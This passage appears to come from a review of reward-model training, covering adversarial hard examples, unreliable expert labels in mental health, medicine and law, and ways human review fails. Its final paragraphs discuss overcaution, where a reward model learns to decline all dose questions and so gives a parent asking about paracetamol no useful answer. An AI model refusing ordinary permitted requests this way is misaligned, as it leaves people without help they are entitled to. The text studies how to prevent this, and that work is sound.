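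Redwood's team tried a similar idea in 2022, rewarding a language model for writing text on which two classifiers disagreed. The text lacked variety, and the classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly rejected a harmless sentence rather than because the other had missed an injury.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best. The method generates variants of the answers in those pairs, keeps the variants that reverse the model's choice, and trains a new model with them. The researchers used automatic variants because human labels are expensive, but they note that people could check the variants. Without that check, a variant that introduces an error into a good answer would still count as good. The search is also unlikely to reach subjects missing from the training data, because it starts from existing pairs.

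Training a reward model on difficult examples can improve the policy as well as the reward model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with the hardened reward models outperformed those trained with the ordinary one and tended to stay closer to the starting model. The comparison supports training on difficult examples, but it doesn't test whether people need to review them.

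*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) suggests that separate parts of a reward model's network may handle rare preferences, and that developers could find those parts and train them specifically. This is still a hypothesis, not evidence that the method reduces failures on rare cases.

### Expert labels in medicine and law

An expert can recognise mistakes that an ordinary annotator would miss, but experts may disagree about the cases that matter most. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists with similar training and the same calibrated instructions rated 360 AI-written answers on eight qualities. The researchers measured their consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when ratings differ almost entirely because the answers differ. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers typically consider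 the minimum.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers think the psychiatrists tolerated different levels of risk and held different views on how directive an AI model should be. Some answers about suicide are ambiguous even to experts, although they may look like rare cases that need an expert.

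The researchers found that the psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so a larger panel would not settle which of their approaches is safer for the user. More psychiatrists would solve the problem if the differences were random. In that case, assuming the reported figures describe one psychiatrist's ratings, averaging 10 people's ratings would raise the reliability of the most consistently rated quality from 0.30 to about 0.8. The least consistently rated quality would need 41 people to reach the same level. The study shows how hard it is to get reliable expert labels, but it did not train a reward model, so it does not show how those labels affect a policy.

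Experts are also expensive, so some projects have them label a small sample and use a model to label the rest. For *MedGUIDE* (2025), a test of clinical decision-making, six experts rated 500 randomly chosen questions, and a reward model trained on their ratings rated the remaining 15,500. If ten of the questions concerned a rare condition, the experts would have a 73% chance of seeing none of them. The researchers used the ratings to assess questions for the benchmark, not to train a policy.

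In law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) constrains a model's judgements with criteria that expert legal annotators write for a sound answer. Rules or an AI model then score the candidate answers. A person checks each resulting pair, and the researchers keep only the pairs where the person agrees with the automatic preference. This should make the benchmark's labels more reliable, but it discards the disagreements, which would be useful for finding out what human review adds.

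*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) relies on AI judges for its labels. The researchers had three more models judge the same 2,400 answers and rebuilt the preference pairs from the new judgements. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%. However, the judges' kappa was only 0.379 on whether an answer was faithful to its sources. These checks show that the labels depend little on which model judges the answers, but they would not reveal legal errors common to all four models.

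### How review can fail

Review doesn't help when the reviewer shares the annotator's misconception. Suppose 60% of annotators wrongly believe that a dose is safe for kidney patients, and the project draws its reviewers from the same group. If reviewers have the final say, they correct 40% of the wrong labels but reverse 60% of the right ones, so 60% of labels are wrong both before and after review. An American reviewer might likewise see nothing wrong with an answer that gives a US hotline number to a user in another country.

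Reviewers can also enforce a bad guideline. If annotators are told to prefer any answer that includes a suicide hotline, a careful reviewer will overrule an annotator who marks down an answer for giving a US number to someone who can't reach it. Turning the guideline into an explicit rule would make the mistake more consistent. The guideline has to change, for example to prefer answers that name a service the user can reach, or that ask where the user is when the conversation doesn't show it.

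Even a correct label can cause errors elsewhere, because the reward model applies what it learns to similar requests. Suppose reviewers correct the labels on 200 pairs of answers to kidney patients. In each pair, one answer gives a dangerous dose, and the better one declines to give a number and refers the patient to a doctor. The reward model could learn to prefer declining when the patient has kidney disease, or whenever anybody asks about a dose. In the second case, a parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a child might get no useful answer.

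To prevent this, reviewers can add pairs in which the same behaviour is wrong, as OpenAI did with low-rated refusals to harmless requests. To balance the 200 kidney pairs, they might add 200 questions about ordinary doses in which a clear, correct answer is preferred to a referral. Before using the new reward model, the developer should train a trial policy and test it on both kinds of question. If dangerous doses fall from 10% to 2% but needless referrals rise from 3% to 20%, the developer can add more ordinary questions and train again before release.
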